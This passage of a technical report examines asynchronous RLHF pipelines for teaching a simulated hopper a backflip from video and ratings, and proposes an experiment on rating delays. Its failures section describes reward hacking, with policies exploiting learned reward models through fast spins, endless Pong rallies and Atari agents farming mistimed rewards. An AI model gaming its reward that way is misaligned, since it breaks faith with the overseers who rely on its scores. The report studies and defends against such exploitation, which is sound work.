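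The wrapper can also collect preferences without training a reward model, or train one from saved preferences, so a builder can test each process alone before running them together. However, the wrapper expects image observations and comparisons, so it would need a different network, a demonstration beside each clip and a rating screen. The repository's listing shows no code changes between July 2021 and May 2025.

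The imitation library runs its steps one at a time, so its loop is synchronous, although the library is based on Christiano's asynchronous system. Its *Preference Comparisons* defines an iteration as training the agent on the reward model and then training the reward model on newly gathered preferences. In the log from the library's tutorial, the program collects clips, gathers 20 preferences and then trains the agent for 1,000 steps.

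The tutorial divides 200 comparisons into groups of 20, 51, 41, 34, 29 and 25. After the first group, the sizes follow a rate that halves over the run. This is the library's default and the same gentle decay as in the hopper schedule above.

The name of imitation's "comparison queue" is misleading. The queue holds comparisons that already have an answer, so limiting its size removes old training data and doesn't limit the number of clips waiting for a person. With only 350 ratings for the hopper, this queue should have no size limit.

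The imitation library seems the best starting point for a hopper pipeline whose stages run in turn. Its loop already has the right order, and by default it reports an error if episodes differ in length, since those differences can reveal information about the task. The documentation lists only simulated preferences as available, so a builder would need to replace the preference gatherer with a rating screen. The builder would also need to replace the comparison loss with the similarity network's loss.

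RLHF-Blender could supply some of that human part. It is a configurable interface that collects several kinds of feedback, logs the feedback and what users do on the screen, and works with MuJoCo environments. The builder would still have to connect its log to the policy and network versions.

### Robots that learn while they work

Newer systems have to keep working while they learn, so stopping everything for a rater is less practical. *SOP* used ten two-armed robots to restock groceries, fold laundry and assemble boxes. Each robot runs a recent policy and uploads its episodes, while a central learner trains without waiting for any particular robot. If the network fails, a robot can store episodes locally and upload them later.

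In SOP, people take over when a robot is about to fail, and the policy learns from their corrections. This feedback is much more direct than a rating because a correction shows what the robot should have done, while a 2 out of 5 shows only that something was wrong. This version also has no reward model to update. Another version uses reinforcement learning, but the learner trains the value function beforehand and keeps it fixed. SOP therefore has to manage old policies, but not a changing learned reward.

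The grocery task shows how the number of robots affected learning over three hours:

| Robots | Success after 180 minutes (%) | Minutes to reach 80% success |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80.5 | 173.6 |
| 2 | 88.7 | 126.5 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 71.7 |

SOP describes this as near-linear scaling, but four robots were 2.4 times as fast as one. The gain is still useful, and four robots also reached a higher success rate. Adding simulators to a hopper pipeline is unlikely to bring the same gains, because the pipeline is short of human ratings and more simulators would only finish the work between ratings sooner.

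SOP's method for mixing old and new data is more relevant. For each task, the learner compares its average loss on new robot data, l_on, with its loss on older demonstrations, l_off. Both averages cover the last 200 training steps. The share of new data is:

$$\omega=\frac{\exp(\alpha\, l_{\text{on}})}{\exp(\alpha\, l_{\text{on}})+\exp(l_{\text{off}})}$$

The constant α is greater than 1, which favours new data, and the system keeps the share of new data between 20% and 80%. For example, when α is 1.5 and the loss is 0.8 on new data and 0.5 on old data, new data make up 67% of the batch.

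The same formula could set the share of recent ratings in the similarity network's batches, instead of fixing it at half. If the network predicts recent ratings badly, it would train on them more, and if it gets worse at recognising falls, it would train more on older ratings. The formula should use losses on held-out ratings, because a network can reach a low training loss on ten recent clips by memorising them. With so few ratings, the share would be noisy, so it would be important to keep it within the limits of 20% and 80%.

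### Assistants that learn from replies

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains language-model assistants on how people respond to them. If a user repeats a question, the previous answer was probably unsatisfactory. The assistant can also learn what to change from a reply such as "you should have checked the file first".

Four components run independently. One serves answers, one is the user's device or another environment, one judges earlier answers, and one trains the assistant. A judging model reads each answer together with the user's next message and votes several times on whether the answer was good, bad or neutral. The majority vote becomes the reward. If the message contains a useful correction, the judging model also writes a short hint, and training moves the assistant towards the answers it would have given with that hint.

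The user never waits for this to finish, because the server continues with its current model and installs new weights only at set boundaries. A session identifier keeps different users' conversations apart. The system also separates the assistant's main answers from background requests, such as organising its memory, and trains only on those answers. The hopper needs the same kind of label for behaviour that shouldn't affect training, such as clips from a policy that someone is only testing.

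Feedback can still be missing, because the reaction to an answer comes only in the next message. If a user closes the conversation after the final answer, that alone doesn't show whether the answer solved the problem or the user gave up. The hopper pipeline avoids this ambiguity by collecting ratings, but it needs a person willing to give them.

The assistant adapted to individual preferences within about 10.3 sessions on average. However, Wang and colleagues used simulated users, so the experiment doesn't test how well the assistant learns when real people reply hours later or stop replying.

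## Failures and how to recognise them

The most serious failure occurs when the policy finds behaviour that the similarity network overrates, and trains on it before anyone has rated it. Suppose raters have given a 4 to several clips in which the hopper rotates backwards. The network may learn that faster backward rotation is better. The policy then makes the hopper spin much faster than the robot in the video, the network predicts a 5, and the hopper crashes. A person would give the spin a 2, but until someone does, each policy update makes the spin more likely. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, or *overoptimisation* when it results from training too long against one reward model.

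### Why optimisation finds the network's mistakes

This can happen even if the network's errors average out to zero. Suppose 1,000 movements should all score 2, and the network's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of its 1,000 predictions will be about 3.6. With only ten movements, it would be about 2.8. A policy that maximises the prediction therefore also favours the largest overestimates. Similar movements tend to have similar errors, so a real policy samples fewer independent errors than this example suggests, but it has millions of steps in which to find large ones.

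Movements also differ in how good they really are. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true quality and σ that of the network's errors. If both follow normal distributions and are independent, the share of a predicted gain that is real is, on average:

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Early in training, some movements are far better than others, and with τ = 1 and σ = 0.5, 80% of the predicted gain is real. Later, the policy chooses between nearly identical backflips, and with τ = 0.2 and the same σ, only 14% of it is real.

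*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that, with a fixed reward model, true performance usually improves for a while and then often gets worse, although the predicted reward keeps rising. The formula explains why the real gains shrink, but performance falls only if the errors also grow as the policy moves away from the behaviour that people rated. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise says that, for language models, a reward model can fit the old preference data well and still misjudge the outputs that appear after optimisation. These outputs can be repetitive or far too long yet score highly.

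### When all the labels come at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested what happens if labelling stops before the policy begins to improve. They collected all the labels from simulated raters at the start of training and compared the results with their usual system. The robot tasks had 700 labels and five runs each. The Atari tasks had about 5,000 labels and usually three runs each.

Agents trained only on early labels did poorly. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model captured only part of the true reward because the agent's behaviour changed after the labelling ended.

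An untrained Pong agent often misses the ball and seldom scores, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few winning ones. The hopper's 200 opening clips are similarly one-sided. A network trained only on them might learn to penalise falling over and reward standing upright, and the policy could then stand still for most of the video.

The hopper has some protection against endless repetition. Its reward depends on the current frame of the video, so it can't repeatedly collect the reward for a good take-off. But the network can still overrate a different wrong movement at each frame.

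### When a finished reward model stops learning

For each of their nine games, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run with simulated labels, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. None of the new agents did significantly better than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, although having a fully trained reward model from the first step should have made the task easier.

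In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this partly to mistimed rewards. Their reward models matched the game's score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, so an agent could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment. For instance, if a model gives the reward for collecting an object just before the agent touches it, the agent can earn that reward repeatedly by approaching the object without ever collecting it.

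If labelling continues during training, a rater can mark reward hacking as bad once it becomes common enough to appear in the clips. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. When labelling continued, performance still sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when many labels were wrong.

More labels don't help if the raters favour the wrong thing. In Pong and Breakout, human raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Under the learned reward, dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, raters punished deaths that didn't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. A rater who cares too much about a safe landing could similarly teach the hopper not to jump.

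### Late ratings and missing ratings

If the rater leaves and training continues, the similarity network is effectively frozen, so the Atari results are a good reason to pause policy training after a long gap in ratings. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of late ratings.

Human labels arrived much later than simulated ones in these experiments, and some runs with human labels did worse. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the worse performance to the raters' preferences and mistakes. They never gave the same labels to two agents with different delays, so the results don't show whether a delay of a million steps is harmless or already lets an agent exploit the reward for much of the run.

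The frozen-model test also changed two things at once, by stopping the labels and starting a new agent from scratch. When a rater takes a break during a run, the hopper policy keeps its existing skills, so it may avoid some loopholes that a new agent would find. It could also find others, because it is already exploring behaviour close to the limit of what people have rated.

The delay that matters is the time until someone rates the overrated behaviour, which can be much longer than the time until the next rating. If 5% of clips show the fast spin, a session of ten randomly chosen clips has a 40% chance of including it. If 20% show it, the chance is 89%. The spin may therefore have to become fairly common before anyone notices it.

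Spreading the ratings over the video makes this worse for a fault that occurs at one moment. The procedure in the previous section always chooses the part with the fewest ratings, so each of the 27 parts comes up only about once in three sessions. If a bad landing appears just after its part has been rated, the policy may train on it for more than a million steps, or over 200 updates, before anyone rates it.

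A builder can shorten this delay by using three of the ten clips in each session to look for overrated behaviour. The program picks the clips with the highest predicted ratings from the newest batch, and the rater judges them without seeing the predictions. This follows the advice in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) to track examples with unusually high reward but little independent support. The clips then cover the video less evenly, but that seems worth accepting to find a serious error two sessions earlier.

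### Why an old network can fail a new policy

A successful backflip doesn't prove that the similarity network is a good reward. The network only had to guide one policy through one sequence of changes, and it was corrected along the way. A new policy starts with different random weights and may pass through behaviour that the first one never produced.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They trained a policy and a reward model together, then froze the reward model and trained new policies on it from scratch. Every original run used 2,000 simulated comparisons, but the total amount of reinforcement learning varied, up to 8 million steps. They did ten original runs for each amount and trained five new policies per run.

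With more reinforcement learning, the original policies did better but the new policies did worse. In the 8-million-step run that McKinney and colleagues examined, most of the labelled clips showed good running, while clips from a 1-million-step run covered bad, middling and good running more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model in the longer run had learned too little about the transition from bad to good running, which a new policy has to go through.

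The illustrative hopper run gets only one rating per 53,000 steps after the opening stage, while the 8-million-step cheetah runs had one comparison per 4,000 steps. But more than half of the hopper's ratings are of random movement, so its network should at least recognise an untrained policy's worst attempts. The most likely gap is in the middle of training, among the clumsy half-flips that the first policy passed through quickly.

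A simpler experiment showed the reward model's errors directly. An agent moved around a 20 by 20 grid divided into two rooms and received reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies spent most of their time there, so the reward model had few examples from the outer room and sometimes gave high rewards to places in it. Some new policies went to those places and earned almost no true reward. When the reward was the average of five models, every new policy did at least as well as the original, because the models seldom made the same large error in the same place. The original policies did about equally well with one model or five, so evaluating only those policies would not have revealed the difference.

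This evidence comes from simple tasks with simulated labels, and in another small grid, more reinforcement learning did not harm the new policies in this way. Even so, the evidence gives a second possible explanation for the Atari failures, since those agents also started from scratch.

Someone training a hopper may need to start a new policy after losing a checkpoint, or may want to try a larger policy network. In either case, reusing the similarity network without more ratings would be unwise. A rater should judge the new policy's early clips, and these ratings should be added to the old ones. To test the similarity network, they can train a new policy with no new ratings and ask someone to judge the result. This takes little more than an hour of simulation.

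### What repeated retraining can repair

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, examined whether updating the reward model removes overoptimisation or only postpones it. They repeated the whole RLHF cycle four times with a small language model. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model simulated people's choices between answers to 1,000 instructions. A much smaller reward model learned from these choices, and the policy trained on its predictions. They ran most versions of the experiment eight times.

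The gap between predicted and true reward shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. In the first round, the true score became negative once the policy moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each round kept positive true scores at similar distances.

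Training on all the choices so far worked better than training on only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round, which supports keeping all the hopper's ratings. Average scores could also hide a mismatch between predicted and true rewards. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions, the mismatch grew again as the policy moved far from its starting point. This is a reason for a hopper builder to check the highest predictions separately.

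The results for the policy are more worrying, because an asynchronous pipeline normally continues with the same policy after each reward update. When Wolf and colleagues did this, the policy exploited the reward model again in the second round and never recovered, with an average true score no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Its entropy had fallen, so it tried too few alternatives to benefit from the better reward. Restarting from the original model in every round was the most reliable choice.

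The hopper's initial policy can only move at random, unlike a language model's, which already writes sensible text. Restarting the hopper would therefore throw away everything it has learned, and might also cause the failure that McKinney and colleagues found. A better compromise is to save and keep a policy checkpoint at the end of every rating session. If the builder finds during a session that the policy has been exploiting the network, they can return to the last checkpoint with good ratings and continue with the corrected network.

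It may be possible to correct the reward model without new ratings. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives old labels more weight if the current policy is likely to produce the same responses. On a summarisation task judged by another model, this method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%.

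Much of this gain may come from another change in the method, which moves the point from which it measures policy drift and so gives the policy more room after each update. In a test with one run per version, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with only this change won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. The reweighting itself was very mild because the method raises each importance ratio to the power 0.001 to limit noise, which reduces even a ratio of e¹⁰⁰ to about 1.1.

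For the hopper, reweighting has a more basic limit, because no weighting of the old clips will show how a person would judge a fast spin if nobody has rated one. Very frequent updates can also do harm, even when each new reward model is better than the last. In their experiment, Ackermann and colleagues got worse results when they retrained the reward model every 25,000 or 50,000 samples instead of every 100,000. They suspect this happened because they reset the critic at each change and it needed time to become accurate.

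### Faults that don't stop the program

Ordinary programming mistakes can look like reward hacking or slow learning. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Matthew Rahtz, 2018) describes several from his reproduction of Christiano's system. Rahtz expected the project to take three months, but it took eight. Getting the system to work on a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing the first version.

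At first, none of his training runs succeeded. He fed the game images to both the policy and the reward predictor, but remembered to normalise them only for the policy. The reward predictor's accuracy looked fine, so he had no obvious reason to suspect it. He took a couple of months to find the problem, which also involved reward normalisation.

Training worked much better when he gave the network the difference between successive frames instead of the frames themselves, but he couldn't explain why. Subtracting one frame from the next turns an unchanging background into zeros, and this led him to the missing normalisation.

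Accuracy measures only how often the network ranks two clips correctly, so a network with high accuracy can still give rewards on the wrong scale or at the wrong steps within a clip. For the hopper, high accuracy on ratings has a similar weakness because each rating covers about nine frames.

Another of Rahtz's bugs was in dropout. His network processed two clips with the same weights but switched off different random units for each, so even identical clips could get different scores. When he corrected this, training stopped working, although the prediction accuracy looked the same. Ibarz and colleagues blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the human demonstrations and in the agent's own frames, and the agent's score fell to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

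A hopper pipeline can catch many such differences with a fixed test clip. With each published version of the network, the trainer saves the clip's raw states and actions, the demonstration frames and the network's predicted ratings. The reinforcement learning process then runs the same raw data through its own code, and should refuse the new network if its predictions differ from the saved ones by more than rounding error. This would catch normalisation that is missing from one process. To catch normalisation missing from both, the builder also has to check the range of each input as it enters the network.

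Timing can also reveal faults. Rahtz noticed that his program processed slightly fewer frames per second as it ran, but he ignored the slowdown and missed a threading bug for several months. He recommends measuring how fast each queue moves, how long each part of the training loop takes and how much memory each component uses. In an asynchronous pipeline, a stalled process may produce no error because the others keep running.

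A single failed run after a change to the code is weak evidence that the change caused the failure, so repeated runs matter. Settings that Rahtz thought were reliable worked in only one of three repeats, on a task as simple as moving a dot to the centre of a square.

### Telling one failure from another

The most useful warning sign is the gap between the network's prediction for a clip and the rating a person then gives it. The program has to save the prediction before the network trains on that rating. If these gaps have a standard deviation of 1, their average over ten clips has a standard error of about 0.3. A change of 0.2 in the average between two sessions therefore means little, but a change of 1 is worth investigating.

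This average should exclude the clips chosen for their high predictions, because the highest predictions tend to be too high even when the network is unbiased, as the example of 1,000 movements showed. A change in the gap matters more than its size, because sampling the classes equally can raise every prediction.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Distinguishing check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward rises while fresh ratings stay flat | The policy is exploiting the network, or the rater has become stricter | Repeat some old clips. If their ratings hold steady, suspect exploitation | Pause the policy, rate its highest-scoring clips, retrain the network and return to an earlier checkpoint |
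| The reward jumps when a new network arrives | The scale has changed, or the network has changed its judgement | Score the same stored clips with both versions and compare their order | Correct the scale if the order is the same. Otherwise test both versions on held-out ratings |
| Policy entropy collapses | The policy has mastered the movement, or has settled on a bad one too early | Look at fresh ratings of its latest clips | Leave a good policy alone. For a bad one, use an earlier checkpoint and a larger entropy bonus |
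| The clip queue keeps growing | The rater is slow or absent, or the rating screen has stopped working | Compare clips added and ratings saved per minute, and submit a test rating | Apply the pause rules, remove expired clips or repair the screen |
| The network predicts only 1s | Low ratings dominate its training, its inputs are faulty, or the policy really is that bad | Score stored clips that people rated 4 or 5 | If these also get 1s, check the inputs and class sampling. Otherwise collect more varied behaviour |
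| Accuracy looks good but the policy doesn't improve | The inputs or rewards have the wrong scale, or the policy code has a fault | Send the test clip through both processes, then train the policy on a simple hand-written reward | Repair the part that fails its test |
| Steps per second slowly fall | A threading bug or a memory leak | Time each part of the loop and record its memory use | Fix the fault before comparing training results |
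| A new policy fails with an old network | The ratings don't cover the new policy's early behaviour | Compare predictions with fresh ratings of its early clips | Add these ratings and retrain the network |

Entropy is the easiest of these signs to misread. Rahtz found it a much more sensitive indicator of training progress than the reward per episode. But entropy falls both when training goes well and when the policy gets stuck, so only the ratings can distinguish the two.

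A sudden change in reward can also mean that the reward network has improved. If the network has learned from new ratings to score fast spins as a 2, the predicted reward should drop sharply when training switches to the new version, even though the policy hasn't become worse. The critic will need time to adjust, but returning to the old network would bring the exploit back.

Suppose the average prediction rises from 2.6 in session six to 3.5 in session eight, while the average rating stays at 2.4. The gap has grown from 0.2 to 1.1, a change of about twice its standard error. The rater then re-rates five old clips and gives nearly the same ratings as before, so a stricter standard is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the highest-scoring new clips all show the same fast spin, the builder can be fairly confident that the spin explains the gap. The builder should use the ratings of those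 clips to train the next network and return the policy to its checkpoint from session six.

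## What the experiments show and how to test the effect of asynchrony

Gandhi and colleagues tried their pipeline on three tasks: copying a simulated backflip, copying a person's backflip from YouTube, and hopping. The hopper learned a recognisable version of each behaviour, but none of the experiments compares an asynchronous pipeline with a synchronous one.

### The simulated backflip

Gandhi and colleagues made the first demonstration by training a hopper with TRPO on a hand-written backflip reward and saving the 8-second video of its highest-scoring rollout. A second hopper then learned from this video with 350 ratings. A third learned by Christiano's method from 350 comparisons, collected in the same two stages.

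| Training signal | Human judgements | Maximum backflip reward | Backflips in 8 seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hand-written reward | None | 19,859.81 | 2 |
| Comparisons | 350 | 2,064.27 | 1 |
| Video and ratings | 350 | 3,365.18 | 2 |

By number of backflips, the imitating agent equalled the one trained on the hand-written reward. By reward, it reached only 17% of that agent's score. The two measures disagree because the reward doesn't count backflips. If it is the one that OpenAI published, the reward at each step is:

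$$r=\omega\,(1+0.3h+0.1p+0.05b)$$

Here ω is how fast the torso rotates backwards, h is its height and b is the robot's backward speed. The program computes p by multiplying each joint's torque command by the joint's velocity and adding the three results, so p is large when the robot drives its joints hard and fast.

One step lasts 0.008 seconds in the standard hopper, according to Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the documentation for the simulated robot. Eight seconds is then 1,000 steps, which is also the standard episode limit, so Gandhi and colleagues probably used these settings. (The earlier examples with 240 steps per episode assume that the robot acts once per frame of a 30-frame-a-second video. With 1,000 steps, multiplying importance ratios over a whole episode would work even less well.)

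Two backflips rotate the robot 4π radians, so the values of ω add up to 4π/0.008 = 1,571, however fast it flips. At the hopper's starting height of 1.25 metres, the height term raises this total to 2,160. The imitating agent earned about 1.6 times that and the TRPO agent about 9.2 times, so most of the TRPO agent's reward came from something other than the flips.

Joint effort alone can hardly explain so much reward. Even with all three torque commands at their maximum of 1, the joints would have to turn at about 38 radians per second on average. The program may have used the commands before the simulator limited them to 1, or the agent may have found a loophole. For example, if the torso swings back by one radian while the bracket in the formula averages 3, then forward by one radian while it averages 1, the robot gains (3 − 1)/0.008 = 250 in reward and ends up where it started. Four of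 these back-and-forth swings yield nearly as much reward as a gentle backflip.

A perfect copy of the demonstration would still have earned 19,860, because the video shows the rollout that earned it. The imitating agent matched the number of flips but moved quite differently. Raters would have had trouble correcting this because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, torques are not visible on the screen. The result that Gandhi and colleagues call comparable to TRPO's is comparable only in flip count.

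The imitating agent's advantage over the comparison agent also comes entirely from its second flip, since it earned 1,683 per flip and the comparison agent earned 2,064. With 900 comparisons, the hopper in Christiano's experiment could flip, land upright and repeat, so a larger comparison budget might narrow or reverse the gap.

### The YouTube backflip and the hopping task

The YouTube experiment is closer to real use because someone building a video pipeline usually won't have a hand-written reward to make the demonstration with. The experiment used 365 ratings and the same network and settings as before.

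Gandhi and colleagues judged the result by eye, and they print frames of the hopper's backflip beside frames of the person's. They couldn't measure the distance between the two movements because the person's joints don't correspond to the hopper's. But they could have scored the hopper on the backflip reward again, or reported how many of its rollouts contained a complete flip. The experiment shows that the method can produce a recognisable backflip from a real video, but not how reliably it does so.

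In the hopping experiment, the agent with the reused backflip network reached a reward of 767 after 55 ratings and the one with a new network reached 433, while TRPO reached 1,007. The reused network had learned from many more ratings in total, about 405 if it came from the main backflip experiment. The result is evidence for reusing a network that a builder already has, but it doesn't show that 55 ratings are enough to teach hopping from scratch. The score is also hard to interpret because Gandhi and colleagues don't define the hopping reward. The standard hopper gets a fixed reward for every step it stays upright, usually 1, plus a reward for moving forwards. If they used that reward, a robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would score about 1,000.

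### The best rollout is a poor summary

All these rewards are maxima, so they depend on how many rollouts a researcher looks at as well as on how good the policy is. Suppose two agents both average 1,500, and their rollouts vary with a standard deviation of 500. The best of ten rollouts from the first agent would be about 2,270 on average, and the best of 1,000 from the second would be about 3,120. The different number of rollouts alone produces this gap, which is about two-thirds of the one between the comparison agent and the imitating agent.

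Gandhi and colleagues don't report how many rollouts they examined, how many times they trained each agent or how much the results varied. They write that transfer to hopping gives a higher reward "on average", but the figures they report are maxima. Variation between training runs matters here because Christiano and colleagues found that training on learned rewards tended to be less stable than training on the true reward.

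Gandhi's experiments show that the three processes can run at once and produce a backflip. They don't measure the benefits or drawbacks of running the processes at once, because they include no agent trained by the same method with the processes taking turns. Gandhi also doesn't report how long ratings took to arrive, so even a rough estimate of the effect is impossible.

Christiano's experiments leave the same gap, since their simulated raters answered immediately and each task with human raters had only one run.

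### What came after 2019

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the video experiment. In *DIY RLHF*, the software consultancy AE Studio describes rebuilding Christiano's system without the asynchronous design. It explains that a single user can't label continuously, so the reward model or the agent could overfit while waiting for new labels. In its version, the user finishes labelling a batch before the reward model is trained, and then the agent is trained. With two rounds, a simulated cart learned to balance a pole in under 30 minutes. The agents for two Atari games got stuck in partly useful behaviour, which AE Studio attributes to too little training. AE Studio didn't try an asynchronous version, so its reasons for dropping that design are sensible but untested.

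Nicholas Waytowich, who co-wrote the video pipeline paper, later worked on ratings without a video as a co-author of White and colleagues' rating-based method. They ran each simulated experiment ten times and report standard errors. On a two-legged walker, ratings with five or six classes outperformed comparisons. On a four-legged robot, two or three classes outperformed comparisons, but more classes made performance worse. A later paper, *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025), trains a network to predict a rating both as a class and as a continuous score, and learns how much weight to give each. It also uses ten runs, and it leaves real-time ratings to future work.

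In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced the human rater with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that accepts images and text. It rated clips of a robot against a written description of the task. Their method did better than the other model-based rewards on six of seven groups of tasks, with three runs each. The method used 10,000 queries for each simulated arm task, about 29 times the number of Gandhi's ratings.

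Their treatment of wrong ratings could be useful for the hopper. Instead of cross-entropy, they use the sum of the absolute errors in the predicted probabilities. If the model assigns probability p to the rating, this loss is 2(1 − p), so it cannot exceed 2. The two losses differ most when p is small. At p = 0.05, cross-entropy changes 20 times as fast as p, while the new loss changes only twice as fast, so a single mistaken rating affects the network much less. This change improved results more than balancing the classes did, while assuming that 10% of ratings are random didn't help.

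A model that rates clips on demand removes the wait for a person. Luu and colleagues still stop to collect ratings, retrain the reward model and rescore the stored experience before continuing. They also draw clips from the whole store, so a clip may be old when it is rated, even though the rating arrives at once. Nobody seems to have used such a model to compare a hopper clip with a demonstration clip. Its consistency is worth checking first, because four rating classes worked worse than two or three in Luu's experiments, and the hopper uses five.

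Some methods need no ratings. *Towards Learning to Imitate from a Single Video Demonstration* (2019) trains a network to measure the distance between two motion clips, and trains the policy to reduce that distance. This worked on simulated humanoids, a dog and other bodies. The reward still changes during training, but no rating can arrive late. The model in *See Once, Then Act* (2025) takes one expert video of a new manipulation task and predicts the robot's actions without further training. For a task within such a model's abilities, none of the three processes is needed. But moving objects on a table is very different from making a one-legged robot do a backflip, and a rater who dislikes the result can't correct a video-trained model unless someone adds the feedback loop again.

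### Seven arms for the missing experiment

The simulated backflip is a good task for measuring the effect of delay because the demonstrator's states are known. A program can rate thousands of clips by comparing these states with the learner's, and the researcher can delay the ratings by any amount.

All arms would get 350 ratings and 10 million environment steps. This length is plausible because OpenAI's backflip used about 70 hours of simulated time, which is 2.5 to 10 million steps at the 10 to 40 steps per second of Christiano's robot tasks. In all but the two control arms, the program would choose ten clips at each of the 15 session times recommended earlier, the last of which is at step 8 million.

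| Arm | Wait before a rating can be used | Wait in policy updates | Wait at 2,000 steps a second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alternating | The policy stops | 0 | The policy stops |
| Asynchronous, no delay | 0 steps | 0 | 0 |
| Asynchronous, short delay | 10,000 steps | 2 | 5 seconds |
| Asynchronous, medium delay | 100,000 steps | 20 | 50 seconds |
| Asynchronous, long delay | 1,000,000 steps | 200 | 8.3 minutes |
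| Late but fresh | 0 steps, with every session 1,000,000 steps later | 0 | 0 |
| Opening ratings only | All 350 ratings come before policy training | 0 | 0 |

In the alternating arm, the policy also waits while the similarity network trains. In the asynchronous arms, the policy continues, and the new network replaces the old one 10,000 steps later. Comparing the alternating arm with the no-delay asynchronous arm therefore measures the effect of this overlap, and the other asynchronous arms add the effect of slow ratings.

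The last two arms are controls. With a long delay, the network gets its corrections later, and the corrections concern older behaviour. In the late-but-fresh arm, ratings arrive at the same steps as in the long-delay arm but describe the current policy, so any difference between these two arms comes from the age of the clips. The arm with only opening ratings tests whether the experiment can detect a problem. If 350 ratings of random movement teach the backflip as well as the ratings in the other arms do, the task is too easy to reveal one.

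Ideally, everything should run in one program that schedules events by environment step, so that a busy computer can't change the delays. For each random seed, every arm except the last control should start with the same 200 ratings, similarity network and policy. Each group of ten ratings should trigger the same amount of network training. With ten seeds, seven arms need 70 runs and about 97 hours of simulation, which a researcher can divide among several machines.

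### Turning state distance into ratings

Gandhi and colleagues already plotted the squared difference between the two robots' states over time. The simulated rater can use a version of this. For a clip of m steps, let s be the learner's state and s* the demonstrator's state at the same time:

$$d=\frac{1}{11m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\left(\frac{s_{t,j}-s^*_{t,j}}{\sigma_j}\right)^2$$

Dividing by σ_j, the usual spread of variable j, keeps fast-changing velocities from outweighing the angles. The torso angle changes by 2π after one backflip, although the robot looks the same, so the program should first reduce any difference in angle to the range from −π to π. Otherwise a learner that missed the first flip would get poor ratings even if it performed the second one perfectly.

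The researcher then has to convert the distance into a rating from 1 to 5. White and colleagues made simulated ratings by dividing the range of possible reward into equal parts, and they suspect that this hurt performance on the four-legged robot. A better way is to have a person rate about 100 clips from different stages of a trial run. If the person gives four of them a 5, the boundary for a 5 goes between the fourth- and fifth-smallest distances. These boundaries must stay the same in every arm. If the distance often disagrees with the person about which clips are better, the researcher should change the distance before running anything else.

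### Learning per step and per hour

The researcher should test each policy at regular intervals on perhaps 20 new rollouts, measuring the state distance over the whole video and the number of complete backflips. The reward predicted by the similarity network isn't comparable between arms, because each arm has a different network. The researcher should report the average and the result for every seed, and never select the best rollout.

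Comparing the pipelines per step shows how good the policies are after the same amount of experience. Comparing them per hour also depends on how fast the simulator and the rater are. At 2,000 steps a second, 10 million steps take 83 minutes. Alternating adds 12 minutes for the 150 later ratings and, at five seconds per session, about one minute for network training. An asynchronous pipeline is therefore faster overall only if it needs less than 16% more steps to reach the same quality.

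On a physical robot that takes ten steps a second, 10 million steps take 278 hours, so saving 13 minutes makes little difference. But if the rater works eight hours a day, about two in three sessions fall due outside working hours, and each of those is delayed by eight hours on average. Over 15 sessions, the delays total roughly 80 hours, so the asynchronous pipeline could need up to 29% more steps and still finish first. An overnight wait of 16 hours equals 576,000 steps at this speed, which is between the medium and long delays in the experiment.

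Ten seeds per arm will reveal only large effects, giving an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. In the cheetah runs of Hu and colleagues, the standard deviation was 109, so that difference would be more than a fifth of the average score. Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that a delay is harmless. If the standard deviation is 10% of the score, showing that a delay lowers the score by less than 5% takes at least 32 seeds per arm. It makes sense to run ten seeds first and then add more to the two or three arms where the answer matters.

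### Which result would favour which arrangement

| Result per step | Arrangement it supports |
|---|---|
| All four asynchronous arms are within 5% of alternating, and the arm with only opening ratings is clearly worse | Let the processes run freely |
| Short delays do no harm, but long ones do | Run freely up to a limit, set no higher than the longest harmless delay |
| Even the arm with no delay is worse than alternating | Take turns, unless the time saved makes up for the loss |
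| The long-delay and late-but-fresh arms are equally poor | Collect more ratings early, since lateness does the harm and the age of the clips doesn't |
| The late-but-fresh arm is clearly better than the long-delay arm | Keep the queue short and drop old clips before anyone rates them |

The second result seems the most likely. With no delay, the first network trained on the policy's own behaviour comes into use at about step 388,000. With the long delay, the policy trains until step 1,388,000 on a network that has learned only from random movement, which leaves plenty of time to learn a bad habit. A delay of two policy updates probably makes no measurable difference. Both predictions are guesses, and the effect of 20 updates is less clear.

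### Repeating it with people

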